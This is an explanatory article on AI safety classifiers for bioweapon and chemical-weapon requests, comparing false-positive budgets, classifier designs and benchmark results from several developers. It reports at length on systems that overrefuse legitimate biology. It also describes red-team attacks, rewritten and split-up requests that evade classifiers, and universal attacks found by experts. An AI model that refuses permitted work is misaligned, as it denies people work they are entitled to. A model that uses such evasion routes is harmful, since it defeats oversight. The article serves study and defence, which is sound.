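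The example also assumes the developer knows that 100 conversations were harmful. In real traffic, the five that the classifier missed would be hidden among more than nine million unflagged conversations. Developers can estimate false positives by reviewing a sample of blocked conversations, but they have to estimate recall mainly from attacks they stage themselves.

Recall measured per conversation can overstate how well a classifier protects against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, and one answer rarely gives an attacker everything they need. The developer can also learn more from repeated blocks on one account than from a single block, provided somebody looks for the pattern.

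### Whose requests count towards the budget

A limit on the average false-positive rate can still allow a much higher rate for some users. If 1% of the 10 million conversations concern biology and all the wrong blocks fall on them, an overall rate of 0.05% means the classifier wrongly blocks 5% of biology conversations. At an overall rate of 0.38%, it wrongly blocks 38% of them, though a developer could advertise either overall rate as small.

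In Anthropic's research, Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe with separate classifier models, setting each to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The probe still flagged more harmless scientific requests than the others did. WildChat contains all sorts of conversations, so a classifier can stay within the 0.1% limit even if most of the requests it refuses come from scientists.

The sample also affects how much a classifier blocks in use. Two of the systems the team had set to 0.1% on WildChat refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. Both rates were lower than planned, but one was nearly twice the other, so a limit set on one sample of conversations may not hold elsewhere.

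Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for Google DeepMind's probes using a sample of ordinary traffic and short attacks. They left out the harmless requests that most resemble attacks, which they kept for training and the final tests. They describe harmful cyber requests as very similar to common defensive ones, so a threshold that suits ordinary users might still block many security professionals.

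A developer could avoid the problem by setting a separate limit on false positives for the people most likely to be blocked, such as blocking at most 5% of legitimate biology questions. To measure that rate, it would need a trustworthy set of such questions, and somebody would have to decide which ones belong in it.

### A budget tested on biology questions

Mahato (2026) tried out such a budget in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*. Mahato sent biology questions to commercial models and passed their draft answers through an additional filter, which could allow a draft, attach a warning, remove parts of it or refuse. Anything other than allowing the draft counted as an intervention, and the budget permitted interventions on at most 20% of legitimate questions.

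A small sample can make a filter look better than it is, so Mahato applied the limit to an upper confidence bound, which the true rate is very unlikely to exceed. Mahato also adjusted the bound for the number of filters and thresholds tested, because testing more options makes it more likely that one looks good by luck. From 22 thresholds, Mahato chose the lowest one whose bound stayed within 20%, which kept as many of the filter's interventions as the limit allowed. If no threshold qualified, the combination of model and filter failed.

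This caution can make a filter less useful. In the main comparison, a filter that intervened on none of the 90 questions used to set its threshold still had an upper bound of about 10%. Adding more filters to the comparison made the bounds stricter, and for one combination the chosen threshold rose from 0.35 to 0.75. Although the filter itself had not changed, the difference between its intervention rates on dual-use and benign questions then fell from 57 percentage points to 28. With more test questions, Mahato could have kept the same level of confidence while losing less of that difference.

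Some combinations never had a chance of meeting the budget, because the model's provider had already refused too many questions. Mahato proves this in a few lines. Let *P* be 1 if the provider refuses a question and 0 if it doesn't, and let *D* be 1 if the added filter intervenes on a question that reaches it. The final outcome is

*I* = *P* + (1 − *P*) × *D*

The second term can't be negative, so the overall rate of intervention can't be lower than the provider's own rate. A later filter can add blocks, but it can't restore a draft that the provider refused to supply. If the provider refuses more than 20% of legitimate questions, no threshold on the filter can bring the total under 20%. A hospital that buys access to a model can likewise make the safeguards stricter but can't undo the provider's refusals.

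Mahato measured this floor on 181 questions that a public dataset, Bio Over-Refusal, labels as legitimate:

| Model | Legitimate questions the provider refused |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% |

Both Claude models were over the budget before any filter ran. Mahato counted a refusal only when the service marked it as one and returned no text, so a written refusal from Gemini or o4-mini would have counted as a draft answer. The figures therefore measure how often the providers' systems cut off a request, and the zeros for Gemini and o4-mini don't mean that those models answered everything.

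A later test shows that the result depends heavily on the choice of questions. Mahato set thresholds for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash using ordinary laboratory research tasks. Two of the six combinations of model and filter met the 20% budget and also intervened more on dual-use questions than on benign ones. Both used Opus 4.5, with upper bounds of 14.3% and 12.8%. But they intervened 49% and 45% of the time on benign questions closer to the boundary, which Weidener and colleagues had matched by topic with riskier ones.

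The two passes were due to Anthropic's own safeguards, not the added filters. The safeguards had refused all 47 dual-use questions and 21 of the 47 benign ones, so no dual-use question reached a filter. Anyone who looked only at the final outcomes would have thought both filters could tell dual-use questions from benign ones.

Mahato then tested the two combinations on 104 new pairs of questions, each with one that a public dataset says a model should answer and one that it should refuse:

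| Added filter | Interventions on questions to answer | Upper bound | Interventions on questions to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini model | 40.4% | 51.8% | 88.5% |
| Word-based rules | 29.8% | 40.9% | 91.3% |

Both intervened much more often on the questions marked for refusal in the dataset, but both exceeded the 20% budget. Anthropic's refusals affected 31 of the 104 questions that should have been answered, or 29.8%, which was enough to exceed the budget regardless of what the filters did. The other 11 interventions in the Gemini row came from faulty output, which Mahato had decided in advance to count as blocks. An attempt to repeat the test with another provider's model failed because the model was unavailable.

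This single-author study used benchmark questions rather than real traffic, so its percentages don't show how often working biologists get blocked. Experts did not settle which questions were legitimate. A model generated the dataset behind the 104 pairs by expanding 30 handwritten questions into variants, and models also checked the results. The filters were examples built for the study, not the classifiers developers use in production.

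The 20% budget was also an assumption, and Mahato does not claim that it marks an acceptable burden on researchers or an acceptable level of risk. It can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 0.1% because the two limits apply to different groups. If biology made up 1% of conversations and received all the wrong blocks, a 0.1% limit across all conversations would allow a developer to block 10% of legitimate biology conversations.

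## From written rules to a working classifier

A developer has to build a better classifier to reduce both kinds of error at once. Anthropic published its method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), and Cunningham and colleagues revised it in a second paper a year later. The prototype refused almost half of ordinary conversations, while the latest system in these papers refuses about one in 2,000.

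### Writing the rules and generating examples

The constitution has a restricted list and a permitted list. Sharma and colleagues published an example that covers only chemical weapons, with a short restricted list and more than a hundred permitted entries. Many of the permitted entries are ordinary chemistry, such as how batteries work, and others are unrelated to chemistry, such as gardening advice. Phishing scams and ransomware are also on the permitted list, because this classifier is meant to recognise only chemical weapons.

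Some permitted entries use the same words as restricted ones. The rules restrict purifying certain chemicals and scaling up their production, but permit purifying natural gas and scaling up agriculture. Training the classifier on examples of both should make it less likely to flag text just because it contains a word such as "purify".

A language model without safety training then writes requests for the entries on both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. The team paraphrases and translates the examples and rewrites some in the style of known attacks, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same content in many forms. The team also adds harmless texts collected from contractors, not from users' conversations.

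This method lets a developer change what the classifier blocks by editing the lists, generating new examples and retraining, without asking experts to label thousands of texts. The drawback is that the classifier learns from a model's imitations of what attackers and chemists write.

### What the harmless examples do to the boundary

The permitted list describes what the classifier should let through, but it also helps the classifier stop attacks. Sharma and colleagues retrained their classifiers without the examples generated from the list, keeping only the contractors' harmless texts. Including the generated examples improved robustness, the share of attacks that the classifiers stop, by more than 40%.

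The threshold probably explains this. A classifier trained on plenty of restricted chemistry but little harmless chemistry might give a homework question a score of 0.7 and a disguised attack a score of 0.6. To let the homework through, the developer has to set the threshold above 0.7, which also lets the attack through. After training on many harmless chemistry questions, the classifier might score the homework at 0.1 and the attack still at 0.6. A threshold of 0.3 would then allow the homework and block the attack.

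Teaching the classifier about requests very close to the boundary is harder. For the prototype, the team had a model invent attacks and harmless requests as extra training data. The supposedly harmless requests were so similar to the restricted categories that they confused the classifier, and the team left this material out of the later chemical-weapons version.

The team got better results by starting from a model without safety training. Safety training gives a model a broad definition of harm, so it may treat every discussion of explosives as dangerous, even when the rules restrict only chemical weapons.

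In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues also reduced false positives by finding harmless subjects that a classifier blocked too often, adding them to the permitted list and retraining the classifier. This corrects only the errors that somebody notices, so a specialist field with few users could stay blocked for a long time. A year later, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* still described examples aimed at the exact boundary as future work.

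### Training a classifier to interrupt an answer

A classifier that checks an answer as the model writes it has to score the text before it is complete, but each training example has a single label for the whole exchange. A harmful answer can open with the same innocent sentences as a harmless one. If every token counted equally in training, the classifier would learn to score that shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful, and it could cut off harmless answers.

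Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this in their probe by giving some tokens more weight than others. The weight of the token at position *t* is

w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z_s / τ)

Here z_t is the probe's raw score at that token, averaged with the scores of the few tokens before it, and the sum runs over all the tokens in the text. The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. With τ = 1, the team's setting, a token with a raw score of 4 gets about 3,000 times the weight of one with a score of −4.

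If the probe confidently flags a token in a harmless answer, that token gets most of the weight, and training pushes its score down. In a harmful answer, the harmless opening gets very little weight, so the probe can keep its score low until the harmful part begins. The rule penalizes false alarms heavily because a single one ends the answer.

The classifier also has to interrupt an answer before the user sees anything harmful. Sharma and colleagues checked this with 10,000 answers to attack prompts, of which their 2025 system blocked 96.7%. When the output classifier had blocked an answer, they cut the text off where the classifier's score first crossed the threshold. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts, a user would already have seen harmful text by that point.

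### The prototype and its successors

The first prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the team accepted almost any number of false positives in order to stop attacks. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public website. In a trial with cash rewards, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it. None found a single approach that got it to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

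Some participants did get answers to several questions. Sharma and colleagues argue that a classifier that lets some answers through can still prevent an attacker from making a weapon, because the attacker has to complete many steps. In their simplified model, a person has a 95% chance of completing each step with an unguarded model and a 77% chance with the classifiers in place. Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing falls from about 8% to roughly one in 500,000.

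The same multiplication explains why honest research pipelines stall, and it depends on the same doubtful assumption that the steps are independent. The model also assumes that the attacker gets only one try at each step, though Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker could often recover from a mistake by asking again.

The team then expanded the permitted list, varied the training examples more, reset the thresholds and switched to a smaller and cheaper model. With a constitution covering the same subjects as the prototype's, the improved system refused about 1.74% of production traffic. A sample of prompts from the trial had succeeded 14% of the time against a model with only its own safety training and 0.5% of the time against the prototype. They succeeded even less often against the improved system.

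Both error rates therefore fell while the subjects stayed the same. The evidence for the drop in false positives is stronger, because the participants had designed their attacks for the prototype and never had a chance to adapt them to its replacement.

The better-known figures come from a version that covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives within three limits: an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on longer WildChat conversations, a rate of at most 5% on single WildChat questions, and an increase of at most 5 percentage points on OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal.

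The attack success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%, and the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 production conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic noted that the rise was not statistically significant, so chance could explain it. The team also tried using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the classifier, with instructions and examples but no special training. Every version stopped fewer attacks, refused more conversations and cost more than the trained classifiers.

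Better engineering explains only part of the drop from 44% to 0.38%, because the second system also restricted less. The 1.74% figure is a fairer comparison with the prototype.

### Harmless chemistry questions

Sharma and colleagues also tested the chemical-weapons classifiers on harmless chemistry questions. Some came from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and others from GPQA, a test of PhD-level science. Another 1,000 were real users' questions selected from WildChat.

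| Harmless material | What the classifiers blocked |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points more than the model refused alone |
| MMLU chemistry questions | 1.50% |
| WildChat chemistry questions | 3.4%, on top of the 3.6% the model refused |
| GPQA chemistry questions | 26.05% |

One classifier barely raised the refusal rate for the average user but blocked a quarter of the advanced chemistry questions. Few people would defend those blocks, because the questions came from exams.

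Sharma and colleagues think the errors come from the classifier's limited ability. A small model may not understand advanced chemistry well enough to tell a hard question from a dangerous one. They found that larger classifiers generally blocked fewer of the exam questions while stopping the same share of attacks. But they fixed that share at 20% for the comparison, far below the finished system's 95%, so larger classifiers may help less when a developer wants to stop nearly all attacks.

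### Why a second look allows a sensitive first one

In Anthropic's 2026 system, a second classifier checks whatever the probe flags. An example with invented scores shows what the second check adds. Suppose 100 of 10 million conversations are harmful and the developer will accept 5,000 wrong refusals. As in the earlier ROC example, the probe's average scores for harmful and legitimate conversations differ by 3. The second classifier is no better than the probe, but its errors are independent of the probe's. At the sensitive threshold, the probe flags 5.5% of legitimate traffic, about the share of traffic that Anthropic's production probe sends to the second stage.

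| Arrangement | Harmful conversations caught | Legitimate conversations refused |
|---|---|---|
| Probe alone, strict threshold | 39 | 5,000 |
| Probe alone, sensitive threshold | 92 | 550,000 |
| Sensitive probe, then the second classifier decides | 68 | 5,000 |
| Sensitive probe, then both scores decide together | 81 | 5,000 |

Used alone, the probe has to let most harmful conversations through to stay within the limit. With a second stage, it can flag 550,000 legitimate conversations, because 545,000 of them pass the second check without their users noticing. This raises the number of harmful conversations caught from 39 to 68 without any more wrong refusals.

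It rises again, to 81, if the final decision uses both scores. A conversation with a very high probe score then needs less support from the second classifier than one that barely crossed the probe's threshold. Anthropic's production system works this way, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's raw score and 0.45 on the classifier's.

The gain would be smaller in practice, because two detectors that examine the same conversation tend to make some of the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores on attacks were less correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and used less compute.

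Screening in two stages also saves computing. In the team's first version, a separate classifier screened all traffic, using a third as much computing as the larger classifier, and passed on about 10%. The average computing per conversation was therefore 1/3 + 1/10, or 43% of what the larger classifier would use if it screened everything. The probe uses almost no computing and passes on 5.5%, so the average falls to about 5.5%, roughly an eighth of the first version's. Anthropic puts the total at roughly 1% extra computing when the system guards Claude Opus 4.

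### What the 2026 system achieved

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. The table shows how much compute each one uses relative to the older pair of classifiers, with serious failures defined as before.

| Design | Relative cost | Serious failures per million attack queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
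| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

In December 2025, the team ran the new system in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and measured a refusal rate of 0.05%. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But when the team rebuilt the older design for this comparison, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third.

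The new design therefore can't account for all of the larger drop. The 0.38 figure came from a small sample and a constitution that covered only chemical weapons, while the 2026 systems also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two designs before it, but it cost about an eighth as much as the cheaper of them and had a lower rate of serious failures. All three newer designs had lower refusal and failure rates than the old one.

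The failure rates are less certain than they look. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts, which produced one serious failure. At the old design's failure rate, that many attempts would produce between three and four failures on average, but there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. After testing the old design, the team also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards, and the two systems guarded different models.

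No participant in this trial got the final system to answer all eight questions in detail. The version with two exchange classifiers had passed the same test, but experts working outside the reward programme later found universal attacks against it. Finding them took a lot of effort and automated tools, which a well-resourced attacker might also have.

### OpenAI's two stages

OpenAI also screens in two stages but divides the work differently. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a fast classifier that decides only whether a text is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model decides which of OpenAI's biological threat categories the answer falls into, and so whether the user may see it. The system checks users' messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the agent's final answers.

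Anthropic's probe looks for signs of harm from the start, so many ordinary biology questions never reach its second stage. In OpenAI's design, nearly all biology questions do. A biologist's chance of a wrong refusal then depends almost entirely on the reasoning model. OpenAI published figures for both stages:

| Stage | Test material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Texts resembling real traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
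| Reasoning monitor | Deliberately difficult biology texts | 83.8% | 64.7% |

OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content. About a quarter of what it flagged had nothing to do with biology, but those mistakes only lead to a second check by the reasoning monitor. The classifier missed 4% of biology content, which never reaches the monitor. Most biology content is harmless, so the 4% figure doesn't measure how much hazardous content the classifier misses.

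The monitor's test consisted of hard cases, including attacks that an earlier version had missed and texts on the border between high-risk and low-risk research. Biology experts labelled the cases by hand. The monitor missed about one in six restricted texts, and more than a third of the texts it flagged should have been allowed.

Neither figure gives the error rate in everyday use. Precision depends on the share of texts that are restricted. A precision of 64.7% would mean that the monitor wrongly flagged 46% of the permitted texts if half the test texts were restricted, but 11% if only a fifth were. Multiplying the two recall figures would not give the recall of the whole system, because OpenAI measured them on different material.

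The model itself is also trained not to give hazardous answers. Without the monitor, it responded safely to 88% of the difficult prompts that biosafety experts had written to defeat it. Sixteen experts attacked an early version of the whole system and submitted 179 sets of conversations, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's limits for biological risk. For each of those, OpenAI either fixed the weakness or decided on review that the content was allowed. The experts also reported 25 cases in which the model seemed too cautious about safe biology.

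OpenAI says that it accepted lower precision to catch more dangerous content, and that its system will sometimes block safe uses. It also says that experts don't fully agree on which dual-use content is high-risk, so its policy leans towards caution. That disagreement limits how accurate any monitor can be, because if two qualified biologists would label a text differently, the monitor can't match both labels.

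OpenAI seems to have kept the same basic design for at least its next major model. Cunningham and colleagues quote the system card for GPT-5, released later in 2025, as describing a topic classifier in the first stage. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes that model's safety measures as similar to those of earlier models in the series, except for new cybersecurity measures.

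OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and is less likely to refuse harmless ones. But OpenAI ran these tests with the model's surrounding safeguards switched off, and the tests covered many subjects besides biology. The results show that training can reduce both kinds of error in a model's own refusals, but not whether the biology monitors improved.

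OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. This follows the cost rule and uses evidence about the user that isn't in the text of a request. But if OpenAI flags an honest researcher, that person could face false positives across a whole field of work.

### Better at following the rules

Developers have reduced false positives and false negatives at the same time on restricted content. Anthropic did so between the prototype and its successor, and again with the 2026 designs, though the exact size of the second improvement is uncertain. A developer that blames a high false-positive rate on the need to stop attacks should therefore have to show that a better classifier couldn't lower the rate.

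None of this reduces the risk from hazardous knowledge that the rules leave out. Sharma and colleagues trained their chemical-weapons classifier on examples that treated ransomware as permitted, so blocking it would have counted as a mistake. The same would be true of a dangerous biological method that nobody had put on the restricted list. The attack tests wouldn't reveal the omission, because they use questions about content the developer has already decided to restrict.

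Better engineering could widen that part of the coverage gap. A crude classifier that refuses 44% of all traffic probably blocks some dangerous requests that its rules don't mention, and one that matches the rules more closely would let them through.

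## What the restricted category covers and what it leaves out

How much biology a developer restricts depends on who it thinks might misuse the model and how much help that person would need. An amateur who needs guidance at every stage of making a weapon has to ask many revealing questions, while an expert stuck on one step may ask a single question that sounds like ordinary research. Anthropic designed its 2025 classifiers mainly to stop amateurs. By 2026 it was also worried about experts and restricted much more of biology.

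### Rules written for amateurs

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) introduces the classifiers that guarded Claude Opus 4. Anthropic applies AI Safety Level 3 protections to a model that may have passed its 2025 threshold for helping amateurs. That threshold resembled CB-1 but also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, because Anthropic believed these "account for the vast majority of the risk", according to a footnote quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering. The main barrier against chemical weapons was still the model's training to refuse.

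In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic expected an attacker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and it counted only harm beyond what the attacker could have done with the tools of 2023. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it did not aim to stop people from extracting single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, such as a chemical formula.

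The written rules sorted uses of the model into prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that might be permissible but also relate to the threats Anthropic was worried about. Most arguments about scope concern the last group, because it includes professional research on pathogens and toxins.

Anthropic said it kept the scope narrow partly because extreme restrictions could bring "disproportionate costs relative to their benefits". For that reason, it rejected a stricter reading of its own policy that would have required it to guard against unlikely routes to a weapon as well as likely ones. It also chose a threshold for the production classifiers that was meant to produce fewer false positives than an earlier research version, and warned that this might make the production system easier to attack.

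Anthropic acknowledged that its protection was weaker against attackers who need only a little guidance, and against weapons other than those it had focused on. It provisionally left short interactions out of its main analysis, though it could not rule out that an amateur might get a useful plan in one sitting and carry it out without further help.

### Rules written with experts in mind

In August 2026, Anthropic explained the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 by describing a more capable attacker. It cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and said Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable elsewhere. The model's classifier therefore blocks dual-use virology, toxicology and molecular design even in professional research, and Anthropic designed the safeguards on Fable 5.1 to block the same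 exchanges.

OpenAI switched on its biology safeguards for ChatGPT Agent in 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's caution in dual-use cases can create "high friction for some researchers" whose work is beneficial.

| Rules | Expected attacker | Harm | Role of false positives |
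|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4 (2025) | Someone with basic scientific training | A biological weapon made with weeks or months of AI help | A reason to keep the scope narrow |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 (2026) | Sophisticated actors, including states | Biological weapons, including novel ones | Accepted as the price of releasing the model |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent (2025) | A novice | Severe biological harm | Accepted in unclear cases |

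Anthropic notes in the latest version of its policy that Google DeepMind adopted a broadly similar safety framework. Such a framework defines when a model needs stronger protection, but not which biology questions a filter should block.

### Subjects that the rules omit

Before launching Opus 4, Anthropic ran its classifiers on three sets of biology questions. One set came from WMDP, a public multiple-choice test used as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge, and another from the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory work. The third came from Anthropic's own trial, in which people tried to plan an attack with a model's help.

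| Questions | Share that the classifiers blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP | 64.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 72.3% |
| Anthropic's attack-planning trial | 100% |

The two public tests leave out the most dangerous material, so Anthropic expected its classifiers to let some of the questions through and did not regard these as failures. That omission also makes the blocked questions harder to interpret. The classifiers blocked almost three quarters of a virology test that already excluded some clearly hazardous content. A biosecurity specialist might call that good coverage, while a virologist might call it a high rate of false positives.

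Students, doctors and researchers have legitimate questions about any subject that a developer adds to the restricted list. The subjects left out also tend to be the ones where developers expect the fewest attackers, so restricting them would block more legitimate conversations for each harmful one caught. Suppose that the most dangerous subject attracts 100,000 legitimate conversations and ten harmful ones, while a broader neighbouring subject attracts a million legitimate conversations and one harmful one. A classifier that catches 91% of harmful conversations and wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate ones makes about 550 wrong blocks for each catch in the first subject and about 55,000 in the second.

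Blocks can also spread into neighbouring subjects without any change to the rules. In one experiment, Anthropic retrained a classifier on variations of attacks that had recently succeeded. The success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the classifier wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic thought it had probably started to block general biology more often, and that adding harmless examples to the training data would fix this.

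### Requests that are harmless one at a time

Some questions are hazardous only in combination. One person might ask ten questions that each belong in an undergraduate course but together form part of a harmful plan. A classifier that judges each exchange separately would give every question a low risk score.

Anthropic considered this risk in 2025. It thought an attacker was unlikely to get significant help from questions about seemingly harmless topics because it had designed the classifiers to block such attempts, but it gave no test result showing that they do. It also assumed that an attacker needs dozens of answers. That assumption doesn't help much here, because asking more questions gives the classifier more chances to catch an attacker only if some of those questions are restricted.

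To close this gap, a developer has to look at what a person asks over time. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes software that checks AI-written plans for editing human genomes and includes a monitor that follows a whole session. The monitor caught the split-up requests the team had built it to detect. That shows the idea can work, but not how it would perform against combinations nobody had anticipated.

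A monitor of this kind will mostly flag specialists, because they, like attackers, ask about many related topics. Suppose ten ordinary topics matter to a weapons project, and the monitor flags anyone who asks about at least eight of them. An attacker has a 90% chance of asking about each topic, a researcher in the field 60% and a member of the public 5%. If each topic is independent of the others, the monitor flags 93% of attackers, 17% of researchers and almost no one else. With 1,000 researchers for every attacker, it flags about 180 researchers for each attacker it catches.

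The anonymous biologist who criticised Fable 5's safeguards on Cremieux feared that a history of interest in biology might be enough to get all of a user's questions refused. Longer memory also means storing more of what people ask. Anthropic says its monitoring after the fact is limited by privacy and by how long it keeps data, so it can't always follow a project that lasts for months.

### Hazards carried by data

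A request can also be dangerous because of a file attached to it. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. The string for a toxin looks much like the string for an enzyme in washing powder, and the text around it may not show which one it is.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents handle such requests. Fourteen experts wrote 107 tasks. In 61 of them, which the team calls routine, the agent had to carry out an analysis adapted from published research. The other 46 were fictional projects with a hazard concealed in the attached data, which an agent could find only by examining or transforming the files. The team ran every task three times on each of 16 configurations, which paired a model with the software that lets it use tools. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. All four companies also run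 a filter outside the model.

Depending on the configuration, agents refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the tasks with a concealed hazard. Anthropic's Opus models had the highest refusal rates on both. Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than those with a concealed hazard, so it did worse than random guessing at telling them apart.

To make the tasks difficult, the experts often put alarming words such as "pathogen" in the routine ones and kept them out of the hazardous ones. The percentages therefore don't show how often the same systems make mistakes in an ordinary laboratory. Wintermute and colleagues use the routine tasks to measure how strict a system is, and don't claim that an ideal agent would accept all of them. They point out that a system that refuses one is stricter than the journals that published the research.

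Across the 16 configurations, systems that refused more hazards also refused more routine work, with a correlation of 0.91. Some configurations share a model or a filter, so their results are not all independent. But the correlation fits Wintermute and colleagues' explanation that the wording of a request triggers most refusals. It also suggests that the strictest systems caught more hazards mainly because they refused more biology of every kind, and much less because they recognised hazards.

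The outside filters caused most of the refusals. With GPT-5.5, for example, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks before they reached the model, and the model refused only another 4%. The gap between routine refusals and hazard refusals also widened as the biosafety level rose from 1 to 3. These levels describe how securely a laboratory must contain the organisms it studies, so the systems performed worst on some of the work where false positives and missed hazards matter most.

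A model that has time to examine the data might do better than a filter that reads the words. To test this, the team asked the agents to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% before. But GPT-5.5 also rejected more legitimate tasks. In one configuration, it refused 20% of routine tasks, in addition to the 40% that the filter blocked. The improvement is uncertain because the filters left few hazardous tasks for the models to judge.

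### Why reading the data does not settle the purpose

Even a system that read biological data perfectly could identify what a molecule does but not why the user wants it. A detector that blocked every toxin would therefore block some routine tasks along with hazardous ones. In one of the routine tasks, the user supplies the structure of a venom toxin and asks for molecules that would bind to it, which resembles antivenom development. In one of the hazardous tasks, the user asks for help producing a protein that turns out to be a toxin.

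Current detectors also often misjudge what a molecule does. Ali and colleagues trained a classifier on the sequences themselves, using safer stand-ins for the most dangerous agents. It caught 72% of the toxin stand-ins (95% confidence interval 43% to 89%) and wrongly flagged about 1.1% of the harmless sequences. The version of BioFirewall they released did not include this classifier.

The released software refused none of 288 legitimate plans. That sounds like strong evidence that it has few false positives, but it depends on how different the plans were from one another. If a screen refuses none of *n* independent plans, the 95% upper bound on its true refusal rate is

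1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The bound is about 1% for 288 plans, but the team generated all of them from three templates. If each template counts as one independent test, the bound rises to 63%. Ali and colleagues report both figures. A developer that tests its classifier on thousands of variations of a few harmless questions faces the same problem.

Asking a general language model to inspect the sequences doesn't work well either. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models to design toxins from written descriptions, then checked the answers with software that predicts whether a protein is plausible and whether it is toxic. They took the 631 answers from one of these models and asked five language models to judge which were genuine threats. Of the 631, 320 had passed every software check. The best judge found 56 of the 320 and raised 49 false alarms, and each of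 the others found four or fewer. The labels used to score the judges are also predictions, because nobody made the proteins or tested them in a laboratory.

Specialised prediction software can assess sequences better than a language model, but Quan and colleagues considered it too computationally demanding to run on every answer in real time. A developer could run it only on requests flagged by a less demanding classifier, as Anthropic does with its two-stage systems. That classifier would first have to detect a problem, and requests with a hidden hazard contain few signs of one.

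### A classifier for toxin requests

Quan and colleagues therefore built a classifier, BioSafe-Guard, that reads the user's request but not any sequence. They started from a small language model trained on biomedical papers and gave it 300 requests to design toxins and 300 to design harmless proteins. They then tested it on 631 new toxin requests and 300 harmless ones. The table shows its results guarding Gemini 3 Flash, alongside those of other filters. The last column is the model's score on biology exam questions, which falls if a filter blocks questions the model could have answered.

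| Filter | Toxin requests refused | Harmless protein requests refused | Biology exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 1.8% | 94.0% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 28.2% | 9.3% | 94.0% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 85.1% | 11.3% | 94.0% |
| Same training, no biomedical background | 97.5% | 0.7% | 55.5% |
| BioSafe-Guard | 98.9% | 1.0% | 93.2% |

BioSafe-Guard missed seven toxin requests and wrongly blocked three harmless ones. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard, two general-purpose safety filters, made more errors of both kinds. This supports the case for narrow classifiers, since a small model with a precise target beat larger ones with vague targets.

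The fourth filter shows that a false-positive rate can mislead. It blocked only 0.7% of the harmless protein requests, fewer than BioSafe-Guard did, so a test on those requests alone would have made it look like the more precise of the two. But the exam score fell by almost 40 percentage points, presumably because the filter blocked a large share of the questions. The filter had learned to separate toxins from other proteins but not from the rest of biology.

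BioSafe-Guard would probably make more errors in use than its reported rates suggest, because its training and test requests came from the same protein database and most followed one template. When the team rewrote toxin requests to get past the classifier, the share it caught fell to 92.0%, so it missed about seven times as many as before. In tests that spread a request over several messages, it had caught 97.8% by the third message. The models' own refusals were less reliable against rewritten requests. GPT-5 refused 97.5% of the original requests, but on a set of 50 rewritten ones, 52% of its answers contained a sequence that passed all the checks.

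The harmless test requests were all for non-toxic proteins, so the 1.0% figure doesn't cover requests from people who work on toxins for medical reasons. A chemist trying to turn a venom toxin into a drug, as the developers of captopril did, would send the kind of request BioSafe-Guard learned to block. False positives and false negatives are both likely to be more common for proteins that have hazardous origins and medical uses, because their descriptions can resemble either set of training examples.

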